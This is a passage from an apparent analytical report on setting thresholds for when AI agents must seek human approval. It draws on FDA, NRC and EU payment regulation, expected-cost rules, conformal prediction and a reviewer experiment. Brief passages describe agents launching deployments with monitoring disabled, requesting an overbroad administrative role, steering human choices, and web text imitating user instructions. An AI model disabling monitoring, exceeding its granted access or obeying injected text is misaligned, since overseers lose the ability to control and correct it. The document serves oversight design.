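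The study defines these as approvals that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if wrong, such as starting a costly training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents. But Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which of these approvals any company has committed to reserving for humans as agents improve. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for "certain decisions", without naming them. Current practice is therefore weak evidence of a lasting limit, especially since the study predicts that competition will push companies to delegate whatever still slows them down.

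Weakening oversight is the most widely applicable of the study's examples. Singapore's guidance also calls for human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but an agent's request to change its own permissions may look like neither. For example, some Codex users gave blanket approval to "python" commands, which did no harm in itself but removed review from every later command of that kind. OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, according to the study. A deployer should therefore require a person to decide on any change to the threshold, the list of allowed actions or the logs, however small it seems.

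Reserving a decision for a person achieves little if that person approves whatever the agent proposes. The study cites a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. It doesn't report how often they would have chosen it anyway, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the agents swayed them. The concern is still reasonable because the agent usually prepares the options and the evidence.

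Pistillo and colleagues propose a direct test for this kind of rubber-stamping. The company would plant deliberately flawed proposals among those awaiting approval and measure what share the reviewers override. It would publish the result with its list of reserved decisions and a description of any case in which an agent made one anyway. According to the study, reviewers in similar tests behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so the result probably overstates how vigilant they usually are.

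The test also needs many decisions to be informative. A company that approves a handful of major training runs a year might be able to plant five proposals. If its executives catch four, the measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. The lender, by contrast, could plant 200 wrongly refused applications from invented customers over a few months, and an 80% result would then put the true rate between roughly 74% and 85%.

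## How regulators have fixed a negligible level

Once a deployer has set aside the decisions that must go to a person, someone has to set a threshold for the rest. Regulators have set such thresholds for chemicals in food packaging, radioactive materials and electronic payments. The packaging and payment rules lasted, but Congress revoked the radiation policy just over two years after it appeared.

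### The one-in-a-million risk

American regulators often treat a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as negligible. At that level, a person exposed to a substance every day for life has at most a one-in-a-million extra chance of getting cancer from it. The FDA adopted the figure in the 1970s for traces of animal drugs in meat, after first proposing one in 100 million.

Nobody can observe a risk of one extra cancer case per million people, because about four in ten Americans, or 400,000 per million, develop cancer at some point anyway. Regulators have to calculate the risk from experiments at much higher doses.

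No experiment can show that a one-in-a-million risk is low enough, because how much risk to accept is a judgment. The FDA justifies the level only by saying that it is "generally regarded as very low".

### Half a part per billion in food

Small amounts of the chemicals in bottles, cartons and plastic wrap migrate into food. US law treats these chemicals as food additives, which normally need an extensive safety review. The plastics industry asked the FDA to exempt any chemical that laboratories could not detect in food, using tests sensitive to at least 50 parts per billion. This would have based the threshold on the sensitivity of the test, which is unrelated to how much of a chemical does harm. The FDA waited until it had enough toxicity data to base the threshold on the chemicals' effects.

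The FDA's *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995) sets the threshold at 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet, or half a microgram per kilogram of food. The agency started from 477 chemicals that cause cancer in animals. It measured each chemical's potency by the dose that gives cancer to half the animals, after allowing for tumours that would have occurred anyway. A lower dose means a more potent chemical. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the dose by ten, the potencies formed a bell-shaped curve.

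The next step was to use the results at these large doses to estimate the risk at trace doses. The simplest calculation assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose. Suppose a chemical gives cancer to half the animals when it makes up 250 parts per million of their diet. A one-in-a-million risk is 500,000 times smaller than a one-in-two risk, so the dose that produces it is also 500,000 times smaller, or 0.5 parts per billion. Stronger carcinogens would pose a higher risk at that dose, but the FDA found that most known carcinogens would pose a risk below one in a million.

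Many of the chemicals that companies wanted to exempt had never been tested for toxicity. The FDA therefore asked how much harm an exempted chemical would do if it later turned out to cause cancer. It assumed that people would consume the chemical daily for life, and that the 477 carcinogens were representative of undiscovered ones. It also thought an untested chemical was very unlikely to both cause cancer and be far more potent than a typical carcinogen.

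The FDA had initially proposed a limit of 0.05 parts per billion, ten times stricter than the final 0.5. At the stricter limit, a carcinogen had an 85% chance of posing a risk below the target of one in a million. Suppose that one untested chemical in ten is a carcinogen and that 40% of carcinogens exceed the target risk at 0.5 parts per billion. Of every 1,000 untested chemicals present at that limit, 40 would then exceed the target risk, compared with 15 under the stricter proposal. But hardly any packaging could have met the stricter limit, so it would have saved almost no work, and the FDA settled on 0.5 as a balance between caution and usefulness.

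Toxicology alone could not have determined that number. Food Safety Magazine's *How FDA's Threshold of Regulation Program Works* reports that in 1987 scientists outside the agency considered factors pointing to a practical threshold between one part per trillion and five parts per billion, a 5,000-fold range.

All 20 comments on the proposed rule came from industry. Eight called the limit stricter than necessary, but none of them supplied data to support a much higher one. One commenter wanted the FDA to use the average of the 477 doses instead of the most common value. The agency refused, because weak carcinogens cause cancer only at very high doses, and those doses would dominate the average. If three chemicals cause cancer at doses of 1, 10 and 1,000 units, the average is 337, although two of the three cause cancer at less than a thirtieth of that dose.

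A chemical below the limit doesn't automatically qualify for the exemption. The Delaney Clause excludes known carcinogens at any dose, even though the limit was derived entirely from carcinogens. Manufacturers also can't apply the limit themselves and must ask the FDA, which conducts a shortened review. The agency wanted consistent decisions, since experts can disagree about how much of a chemical reaches food, and it wanted to know what companies were using in case new evidence emerged. It also refused to exempt whole families of chemicals based on tests of one or two members, citing a group of 75 dioxins that vary widely in toxicity. The exemption was still available in June 2026, according to *Threshold of regulation for substances used in food-contact articles* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

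A deployer with a new agent has much the same problem as the FDA with an untested chemical. It has no record of the agent's errors, but it may have records of errors by earlier agents or by staff who used the same tools. It could look at how much damage each of those errors did and set the threshold so that most errors of the same kinds would do only tolerable damage. This works only if the new agent's errors resemble the old ones. The deployer has less reason to expect that than the FDA had to expect untested carcinogens to resemble tested ones, because developers change how agents work.

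### Radiation "below regulatory concern"

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian uses of radioactive material, tried to set a much more general threshold. Its policy (Federal Register, 1990) was a framework for deciding which materials posed so little risk that they could leave its control. Candidates included slightly contaminated land and equipment, consumer products, and very weakly radioactive waste, which would no longer have to go to a licensed disposal site. Smoke detectors, which contain a little radioactive material, were already widely used without continuing controls.

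The policy limited both the dose to each person and the total dose to everyone. For each exempted practice, such as one type of waste disposal, the average dose to the most exposed group should be less than 10 millirem a year. For widely distributed items such as consumer products, the NRC set an interim limit of 1 millirem, because one person might be exposed to several of them. The collective limit was 1,000 person-rem a year, which is the total if a million people each receive 1 millirem. The NRC thought that, below this collective limit, the agency and the companies it regulated had better uses for their resources than reducing the dose further.

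The NRC chose the individual limits by comparison with natural radiation. People in Denver receive 60 to 70 millirem a year more than people in Washington, D.C., and a return flight across the United States adds about 5 millirem. Since these extra doses apparently don't affect where people live or whether they fly, the NRC concluded that the public commonly accepts doses of 5 to 10 millirem.

That inference is weak because few people know these figures, and those who move to Denver get the benefits of living there. People can disregard radiation from the mountains without agreeing to an equal dose from a company's waste. A deployer's reasoning is similarly weak if it assumes that customers will accept as many mistakes from an agent as they already tolerate from its staff.

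The NRC did not claim that the doses were harmless. It assumed that risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, with a 5-in-10,000 chance of fatal cancer for each rem, or 1,000 millirem. The calculation for the individual limit is then

0.01 rem a year × 0.0005 deaths per rem × 70 years = 0.00035

which is a lifetime risk of 350 in a million. The policy mentioned that the FDA and the EPA had used one in a million as their measure of insignificance, so the NRC's limit for a single practice allowed 350 times as much risk. Even its stricter limit for consumer products allowed 35 times as much.

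On the same assumption, 1,000 person-rem causes half a death a year. Commissioner James Curtiss supported having a policy but dissented from this limit. He calculated that 15 exempted practices near the limit would cause five to ten cases of serious harm a year, and he preferred 100 person-rem, in line with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The NRC also let doses below 0.1 millirem be left out of the total. If 250 million people each received 0.09 millirem, the official total could be zero, although by the NRC's own risk figure 11 people would die each year.

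Curtiss also disagreed with the NRC's decision not to ask whether a practice did society enough good to justify its radiation. The NRC had reasoned that a regulator should not make such value judgments. Curtiss thought the NRC should be able to refuse an exemption however small the risk, because otherwise it might have to let a company add radioactive material to a product for a trivial reason.

### How the radiation policy ended

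The policy took effect on the day of publication, and the NRC intended to invite public comment on the individual exemptions that followed. Opposition began before there were any exemptions. Some states wanted to set their own standards for waste and feared that the policy would undermine their efforts to build new disposal sites. Members of Congress warned that unscrupulous operators could hide highly radioactive waste among the exempt material, leaving local governments to check loads of rubbish for radiation.

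According to the NRC (1993), public concern led it to start talks in February 1991 on how the policy would apply to waste. In July it suspended the whole policy while it sought advice from the people affected. It gave up on the talks in December because it couldn't get all the affected groups to take part. Congress revoked the policy in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, along with a 1986 statement on exempting waste, and the NRC formally withdrew both in August 1993.

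Congress left intact the NRC's older power to exempt classes of material, and the agency went back to considering requests individually under its pre-1990 criteria. Exemptions therefore continued, but without a general limit that the public could criticise. A deployer that publishes its threshold may face similar criticism, while one that keeps it private may avoid that criticism without reducing anyone's risk.

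The dispute over low doses returned in May 2025, when President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its assumption that every dose carries some risk, and to consider fixed limits. The agency concluded that the science does not currently support a line below which radiation is categorically safe (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 1 July 2026 it nevertheless proposed dropping the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", while leaving the maximum doses for workers and the public unchanged (NRC, 2026).

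The existing rule requires a hospital or power plant to keep reducing radiation doses below the legal maximum as far as is practical. In its proposed rule, the NRC argues that this leaves too much to individual judgment and leads to excessive caution. The agency would instead set fixed thresholds, with stricter precautions at higher doses, and estimates that industry would save about $9.5 million a year. In July, McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the agency expected to finish the rule in the coming months.

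Instructing an agent to "escalate whenever reasonable" is vague in the same way the NRC complains of. A fixed limit would remove that vagueness, but also the reason to do better once below the limit.

### Small payments and measured fraud

The EU's payment rules adjust the threshold to each company's record. Since September 2019, they have normally required customers paying electronically to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. This requirement, called strong customer authentication, reduces fraud but also interrupts legitimate purchases, much as an approval request interrupts an agent.

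One exemption, in Article 16 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, lets a payment provider such as a bank skip the check on an online payment of up to €30. The provider must also make sure that the customer's earlier payments since the last check either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The €30 limit alone would let a thief with stolen card details make any number of small payments. Because of the second limit, the thief can take only somewhere between €100 and €200 before the provider has to ask for proof.

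Article 18 allows larger payments without the check if the provider analyses each one as it happens and finds it low-risk. The provider must look for signs such as unusual spending, an abnormal location or malicious software. The highest amount it may exempt depends on its fraud rate:

| Largest payment exempt | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
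| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

For each type of online payment, the fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments. A provider with €10 million of online card payments and €5,000 of fraud has a rate of 0.05%, so it may exempt card payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €8,000, the rate is 0.08% and the provider no longer qualifies for the €250 limit.

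Multiplying the largest card payment allowed in each band by the band's maximum fraud rate gives a rough expected loss: 13 cents at €100, 15 cents at €250 and 5 cents at €500. The estimate is rough because criminals may prefer some amounts to others. The rules allow larger payments only when fraud is proportionately rarer, and the limit on fraud in the top band is stricter still. This approach is close to a threshold based on expected harm, except that the probability comes from the provider's records.

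Providers calculate their fraud rate every quarter. A provider whose rate exceeds the maximum must tell its regulator, and after two consecutive quarters above the maximum it must stop using the exemption for that band. It can start again once its rate has been low enough for a quarter. The calculation includes stolen money even if the provider later recovers it, so recovering money doesn't hide poor screening. But it combines checked and unchecked payments. A provider could have a low overall rate because most of its payments go through the full check, while fraud among the exempt ones is much higher. An agent's deployer can avoid this problem by measuring errors among unreviewed actions separately.

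The level came out of negotiation. The European Banking Authority, which drafted the rules, first proposed an online limit of €10 and no exemption based on risk analysis. After more than 200 responses to its consultation, many from payment companies and retailers, it raised the limit to €30 and added the fraud-rate bands. The European Commission then adopted the rules, and the European Parliament and the member states could object.

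EU law also makes the trade-off easier to accept. If a provider skips the check and a thief uses the account, the customer doesn't bear the loss unless they acted fraudulently. The companies that gain from faster payments pay for most of the resulting fraud, which gives them a reason not to set the threshold too high, even where the rules would allow it.

In shops, the EU limit for a contactless card payment is €50, again with a limit on the total value or number of payments between checks. The UK inherited the EU rules and raised its limit to £100 in October 2021. In March 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority let providers choose their own contactless limits for payments they identify as low-risk. EU negotiators provisionally agreed a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, under which the European Banking Authority is to write new authentication standards.

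### Evidence and acceptance

| | FDA, packaging | NRC, radiation | EU, online payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.5 parts per billion of the diet | 10 or 1 millirem per person and 1,000 person-rem in total, each year | €30, or up to €500 with little fraud |
| Main evidence | Potency of 477 known carcinogens | Natural radiation people already live with | Each provider's measured fraud |
| Who bears the harm | People who eat the food | People near the exempted material | Mostly payment companies and retailers |
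| Whose acceptance mattered | Packaging companies and the courts | States, the public and Congress | Payment companies and EU institutions |
| What happened | In use since 1995 | Revoked in 1992 | In use since 2019 |

The NRC's limit was looser than the FDA's, and it failed, but a stricter limit might have met the same opposition. The FDA exempted one chemical in one use at a time and could revoke the exemption. The NRC proposed a general framework for releasing material from its control, and nobody might be able to recover the material afterward. The NRC also needed the cooperation of states that had their own plans for waste.

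The FDA's success also does not show that the public agreed with its level. Nobody wrote in on behalf of the people who would eat the food, and most of them have probably never heard of the rule. When companies benefit from a threshold, their acceptance of it is weak evidence that it is low enough.

Of the three kinds of evidence, measured fraud is the most convincing because regulators can use it to find out within months that a threshold is wrong. By contrast, no one can count the cancers caused by 0.5 parts per billion of a packaging chemical. A deployer can apply the method used for payments to an agent that issues refunds, because it can check the accounts afterwards and count the mistakes. If the agent also handles medical records, the refund figures can't be used to estimate the risk of leaks. Leaks are rarer and harder to notice, and they mostly harm patients, who had no part in choosing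 the threshold.

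## Scoring an action and calculating when review is worth its cost

Payment companies can set a threshold in euros because every payment has an amount. An agent might also delete a file, e-mail a customer or change a password, and none of these actions has a set monetary value. To apply one threshold to all of them, a deployer has to score each action on the features that make it dangerous, then compare the harm a reviewer would prevent with the cost of the review.

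### Features that make an action worth reviewing

In August 2026, Anthropic described a severity scale that runs from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action within the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. A 10 is irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code. Anthropic used the scale to grade past sessions, but a deployer could use the same anchors to score actions in advance.

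The scale combines how much damage an action does, whether anyone can undo it, and how far it reaches. These don't always go together. An embarrassing e-mail to a customer is irreversible but reaches only one person, while taking a website offline for a minute affects thousands of people and is easy to undo. Scoring the features separately helps because they have different remedies. Backups make an action more reversible, and limits reduce its reach. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) classifies actions by reversibility and impact, and recommends nested limits on reach, such as a sandbox, a request cap and a spending cap.

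A command's name is often a poor guide to any of this. One common programming command discards every change not yet committed to the project's history. It is harmless if there are no such changes but may destroy a day's work if there are, so Anthropic shows its automated reviewer the state of the project before the command runs. On a phone, an agent taps "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer" in the same way, and the two buttons can be next to each other.

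Anthropic's second scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action. In one case inside the company, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the account. Granting that role might have been fine if the user had asked for it. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the automated reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it.

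Authorisation makes it less likely that an action is a mistake, but it doesn't reduce the damage to anyone else. Anthropic therefore designed its reviewer never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders, even on request. A user who wants to send them must leave the automated mode or run the command personally. The system must also identify who gave the authorisation, because a web page can contain text that imitates a user's instruction. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a safety system for agents that operate phones, addresses this by fixing the user's goal at the start and treating all later text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction.

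Novelty matters too, because an agent that has issued 5,000 refunds through one payment system has no track record on its first day with another.

A deployer could have a model make a yes-or-no judgment instead of scoring each action. The agent system in *Magentic-UI* (2025) instructs a model to require approval for any action that is "irreversible or is potentially harmful or impactful", and whenever it is unsure. Sending an e-mail or making a purchase needs approval, and an ordinary web search does not. This approach is easy to build, but it treats a $5 purchase like a $5,000 one. Huang and Zhou warn that a classification this coarse stops safe actions, while a very fine one is a burden to maintain.

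### The cost rule

Suppose an action has a probability p of causing a loss L. If the agent proceeds without review, the expected loss is pL.

Review replaces that loss with three smaller costs. The reviewer's time costs c. The reviewer catches a harmful action with probability d, so an expected loss of p(1 − d)L remains. The reviewer may also stop a good action, with probability f, and lose its benefit B, which adds (1 − p)fB. Escalating is worthwhile when

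pL > c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fB

Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides gives

pdL > c + (1 − p)fB

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs. Solving for p shows that the agent should escalate when p, the chance of harm, exceeds (c + fB) / (dL + fB).

Suppose a retailer's agent pays refunds, some of which are mistaken or fraudulent. If a reviewer earns $40 an hour and spends three minutes on each refund, each review costs $2. If the reviewer never stops a good refund, f is zero and the threshold is c / (dL).

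| Loss if the refund is wrong | Chance that review catches it | Escalate if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 80% | 0.625%, or 1 in 160 |
| $400 | 13.6% | about 3.7%, or 1 in 27 |
| $40,000 | 80% | 0.00625%, or 1 in 16,000 |

The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that paid testers stopped in an Anthropic experiment. People checking refunds might do better or worse.

The threshold rises if reviewers also reject some good actions. If they refuse 2% of good refunds and each refusal costs the retailer $50 in lost goodwill, the threshold for a $400 refund with an 80% catch rate rises from 0.625% to 0.93%.

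Staff can apply a sum of money more easily than a threshold of 0.625%. If 1% of refunds are wrong whatever their size, and review catches 80% of the errors, a $2 review pays for itself on any refund above $250. The retailer can give the agent that figure instead of a probability.

### Rejecting, deferring and asking

The rule extends an older one for pattern recognition, the automatic sorting of inputs such as printed characters into categories. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, analysed systems that can reject an input instead of guessing. If the penalty is 1 for an error and a smaller amount λ for a rejection, the system should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct is at least 1 − λ.

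DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju apply the same reasoning to language models. A model should escalate when its chance of error is above the cost of labour divided by the cost of an error. For a $400 refund and a $2 review, that threshold is 0.5%. The threshold in the table is 0.625% because it is based on the assumption that reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, which makes review worth less.

Later research on "learning to defer" took the reviewer's mistakes into account. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system should hand over a case only if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. The refund rule is an example, where the expert's expected loss is p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fB.

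All of these rules require the harm from an error and the burden of review to be measured in the same units. A hospital may be unable to say how many minutes of a nurse's time a leaked medical record is worth. It could instead set a maximum error rate for unreviewed actions and escalate as few as possible, or fix the amount of review and minimise errors among the remaining actions. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which ranks cases by expected loss and rejects those above a cutoff.

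Ranking actions is useful to a deployer because a ranking is easier to get right than a set of probabilities. If overseers can review 200 of an agent's 10,000 daily actions, they should get the 200 where review would prevent the most harm. If reviewing the next action on the list would cost $2 and prevent $30 of expected harm, the deployer needs more reviewers.

Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), added the option of doing nothing. His program LookOut, built at Microsoft, read a user's e-mail and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each choice, both for users who wanted help and for those who didn't, and had the program pick the choice with the highest expected value. This produces two thresholds, one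 between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. The thresholds change with the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone busy with other work, so the program should be more certain before opening one.

The refund agent can also decline a refund without asking, which costs $50 if the refund was good. If reviewers again wrongly refuse 2% of good refunds, the agent should pay a $400 refund when the chance that paying is a mistake is below 0.93%, ask when it is between 0.93% and about 36%, and decline when it is higher. The cost rule alone would send even almost certainly fraudulent refunds to the reviewer.

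LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds themselves. Horvitz observed that anyone who does this implicitly assumes certain costs and benefits, and a deployer can use this to check a threshold chosen by feel. Suppose a retailer's agent must ask about refunds above $100, and again 1% are wrong and review catches 80% of the errors. Reviewing a $100 refund then prevents 80 cents of expected loss, so the rule makes sense only if a review costs 80 cents or less.

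### When reviewers miss most errors

In the table, the threshold for a $400 refund rises from 0.625% to 3.7% when reviewers become worse at their job. The agent therefore escalates less often, even though the refunds are just as risky.

A $400 refund with a 2% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $8 without review. A $2 review that catches 80% of errors reduces that loss to $1.60, for a total of $3.60. If the same review catches only 13.6% of errors, the loss falls to $6.91, for a total of $8.91. Under the rule, the retailer correctly skips the poor review because it costs more than it saves. But the retailer still loses $8 on average, compared with $3.60 if it had the better review.

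A low catch rate is therefore a reason to improve the check. If the deployer only raises the threshold, it saves the reviewers' time but leaves the harm unchanged. If a reviewer catches fewer than one in 200 errors, a $2 review of a $400 refund is never worth its cost, even when the refund is certainly fraudulent, but the agent still should not pay that refund.

The retailer could give reviewers the customer's order history or use an automated reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the automated reviewer stopped 89% of the same commands. If an automated check cost two cents and did equally well on refunds, it would be worthwhile for any $400 refund with more than about a one-in-18,000 chance of being wrong. The retailer could also reduce the loss from a wrong refund, for example by holding each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it.

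The catch rate also depends on when the question arrives. Lin and colleagues point out that two moments in a task can carry the same risk of failure but call for different responses, because the agent can still recover at only one of them. A risk score alone doesn't capture this difference. A reviewer who sees a suspicious refund before the money leaves can prevent the whole loss, but one who sees it an hour later may not be able to prevent any of it.

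### What a review costs

The $2 covers only the reviewer's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information or ask a person for it. The model penalizes asking for both the person's effort and the wait for an answer. If reviewers take three hours on average to respond and each hour of delay costs the retailer $1, a review costs $5, and the threshold for a $400 refund rises to about 1.6%.

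In that model, the agent should keep searching until it has failed a certain number of times, then ask. Another search is worthwhile only if its chance of success multiplied by the cost of asking exceeds the cost of the search. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) uses a similar calculation to decide whether an agent should gather more information before acting.

Suppose refunds each have a 2% chance of error, and a ten-cent lookup of the customer's history can sort them into two groups. One group, with 20% of the refunds, has a 9.6% chance of error, and the other has a 0.1% chance. Escalating only the riskier group lowers the average cost per refund from $3.60 to about $2.36, and the reviewer sees a fifth as many cases. For many agents, a cheap check like this may be a better investment than a more exact threshold.

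Interruptions can also spoil work that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested AI critics that stepped in during an agent's task. Intervening consistently made agents that usually succeeded perform worse, sometimes catastrophically, and gained only one to three percentage points even under favourable conditions. If an agent succeeds at 95 of 100 tasks, and interruptions rescue one failure in five but disrupt one success in 20, they save one task and ruin almost five. The critics gave the agent advice, which is more disruptive than a plain approval, so the result may not apply to a person who clicks "yes". The paper recommends a small pilot that counts both rescues and disruptions, which would suit either kind of review.

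The rule also treats each action as separate, although an agent often builds on its earlier work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If a is that share, h the harm from one unreviewed action when errors don't spread, and β the strength of the spread, the average cost per action is

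(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

If errors don't spread (β = 0), the best policy is to review every action when the direct harm h is greater than the review cost c, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, it can be best to review some actions even when each one's direct harm is less than the cost of a review. In one example, the direct harm is a third of the review cost and the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The model assumes perfect reviewers and identical actions, so a deployer can't use it to choose which fifth to review.

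### Where the rule is fragile

The threshold is only as accurate as the estimate of the loss. A retailer knows what a mistaken $400 refund costs, but leaking a customer list could plausibly cost $10,000 or $1 million. A $2 review that catches 80% of leaks is worth its cost when the chance of a leak is above one in 4,000 at the lower figure, or one in 400,000 at the higher.

Severity scores rank harms but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so a deployer has to convert each level into money or some other common unit before multiplying by a probability. Leaking all of a company's source code scores 10 and deleting some database rows scores 7, but the leak could easily be a thousand times worse. Averaging the scores is therefore misleading. An action that always does level-2 damage has the same average score as one with a 20% chance of level 10 and an 80% chance of level 0, though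 the second could do far more harm on average.

Expected loss also fails to distinguish rare catastrophes from small, more likely losses. A 1% chance of losing $400 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $4 million both have an expected loss of $4, but a small company could survive many losses of the first size and perhaps none of the second. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* lets the agent proceed only if the expected loss is below a limit and the probability of a loss above that limit is below a cap. With a limit of $5 and a cap of 0.5%, this rule blocks the 1% chance of losing $400 but allows the one-in-a-million chance of losing $4 million, because that probability is far below the cap. To guard against catastrophes, a deployer needs a separate, much lower cap for very large losses, or a ban on the actions that could cause them.

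An error rate that low is hard to verify. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent refunds, we can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/n. The retailer therefore needs 480 refunds without an error to show that the agent's error rate is below the 0.625% threshold for $400 refunds. For $40,000 refunds it needs 48,000, which could take decades to collect. Until then, a person should approve refunds of that size, or the agent should have no power to pay them.

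Errors in the estimated probability also matter more when the threshold is low. If a model underestimates every risk by half a percentage point, the agent will pay some refunds of $400 that have a 1.1% chance of being wrong, which is costly but tolerable. For a $40,000 refund, the same error is 80 times the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and they found that models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the model and condition combinations tested.

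One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each category. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds did better on satellite and aerial images. A retailer whose model is overconfident about refunds and too cautious about address changes can likewise adjust the threshold for each.

### What conformal prediction can guarantee

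Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use labelled past cases to set a cutoff, so that the error rate on new cases stays within a chosen limit on average. The scores used to rank the cases need not be accurate probabilities, which makes the methods attractive for agents, whose estimates of risk are often wrong.

Feng and colleagues use one of them in CORA. A model gives each proposed tap or keystroke a risk score between 0 and 1. The developers then take a set of past actions that people or software have labelled harmful or harmless, and choose the highest cutoff for which

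(harmful actions scoring at or below the cutoff + 1) / (number of labelled actions + 1)

is no more than the chosen limit. With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1%, at most nine harmful actions may fall at or below the cutoff. The agent takes new actions that score at or below it. For the others, another model decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider, or abort.

In a test on 150 tasks designed to provoke harmful actions, CORA had a harm rate of 4.4% and intervened unnecessarily 19% of the time. On 150 harmless tasks, it intervened unnecessarily only 0.4% of the time. AutoGLM, a phone agent running without CORA, had a slightly lower harm rate of 3.6%, but its score for handling tasks correctly was 44%, compared with CORA's 80%. CORA therefore made better decisions than AutoGLM about when to intervene, but did not reduce overall harm.

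The guarantee is also weaker than Feng and colleagues describe. They say a 1% limit means that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula counts all proposed actions, including those the agent did not take. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions, takes 200 without asking, and ten of those are harmful, the formula gives a rate of 1%, but 5% of the unreviewed actions were harmful. The formula also gives a $5 mistake the same weight as a $5 million one. To guarantee the one-in-16,000 rate for $40,000 refunds, the retailer would need at least 15,999 labelled cases, with no harmful one at or below the cutoff.

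An agent can meet any such limit by never acting. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) therefore evaluates a method on both whether it stays within the limit and how often it lets the agent act. A deployer comparing products should ask for both results.

An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in a small group of decisions. Suppose 95% of refunds are small, with a 0.5% error rate, and 5% are large, with a 10.5% error rate. The overall rate is 1%, which would satisfy a 1% limit. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) found this pattern in predictions about 50 agents. The predicted ranges were meant to be right 80% of the time and were right 80.4% of the time on average, but only 64.6% of the time for the most volatile agents. Calibrating separately for each group raised the figure for the volatile agents to 80.4%. The retailer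 can calibrate separately for large refunds if it has enough labelled ones.

The guarantee can't cover each individual refund. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each case requires strong assumptions when data is limited. Without them, a method tends to be too cautious on easy cases and not cautious enough on hard ones, where a human reviewer would be most useful.

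Standard conformal methods also assume that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning they come from the same mix and their order doesn't matter. A new type of customer, a redesigned app or a fraudster who learns which refunds go through unchecked can break this assumption. Feng and colleagues compensate for some changes by weighting the labelled actions. If payment apps supply 10% of the labelled actions but 30% of real use, each labelled action from those apps counts three times. Weighting can't correct for an app that is missing from the labelled data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) handles changes in the agent's own behaviour, because developers can calculate how much more often a new version would choose each action. If the situations the agent meets change, developers may have to calibrate again.

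An agent also breaks the assumption in ordinary work, since each step depends on the steps before it. Lin and colleagues conclude that standard conformal methods don't directly cover such sequences. A developer can still apply a guarantee to each step, but if they don't know how the errors are related, they can only combine the guarantees safely by adding up the limits. If each step has a 1% limit, a 20-step task could go wrong as much as 20% of the time.

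## How much review people can do well

The 13.6% catch rate in the refund example comes from a controlled experiment with a coding agent, in which people seemed to catch less as they answered more requests. A deployer therefore has to decide which requests are worth sending and how many a person can answer attentively.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

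The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the commands that only the testers or only the reviewer stopped, and the other numbers in the table come from subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
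| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a deployer had asked both people and the automated reviewer about every command and stopped any that either refused, it would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than with the automated reviewer alone. People might add more as a second check if they saw only the few commands that the automated reviewer flagged as doubtful, but the experiment didn't test that.

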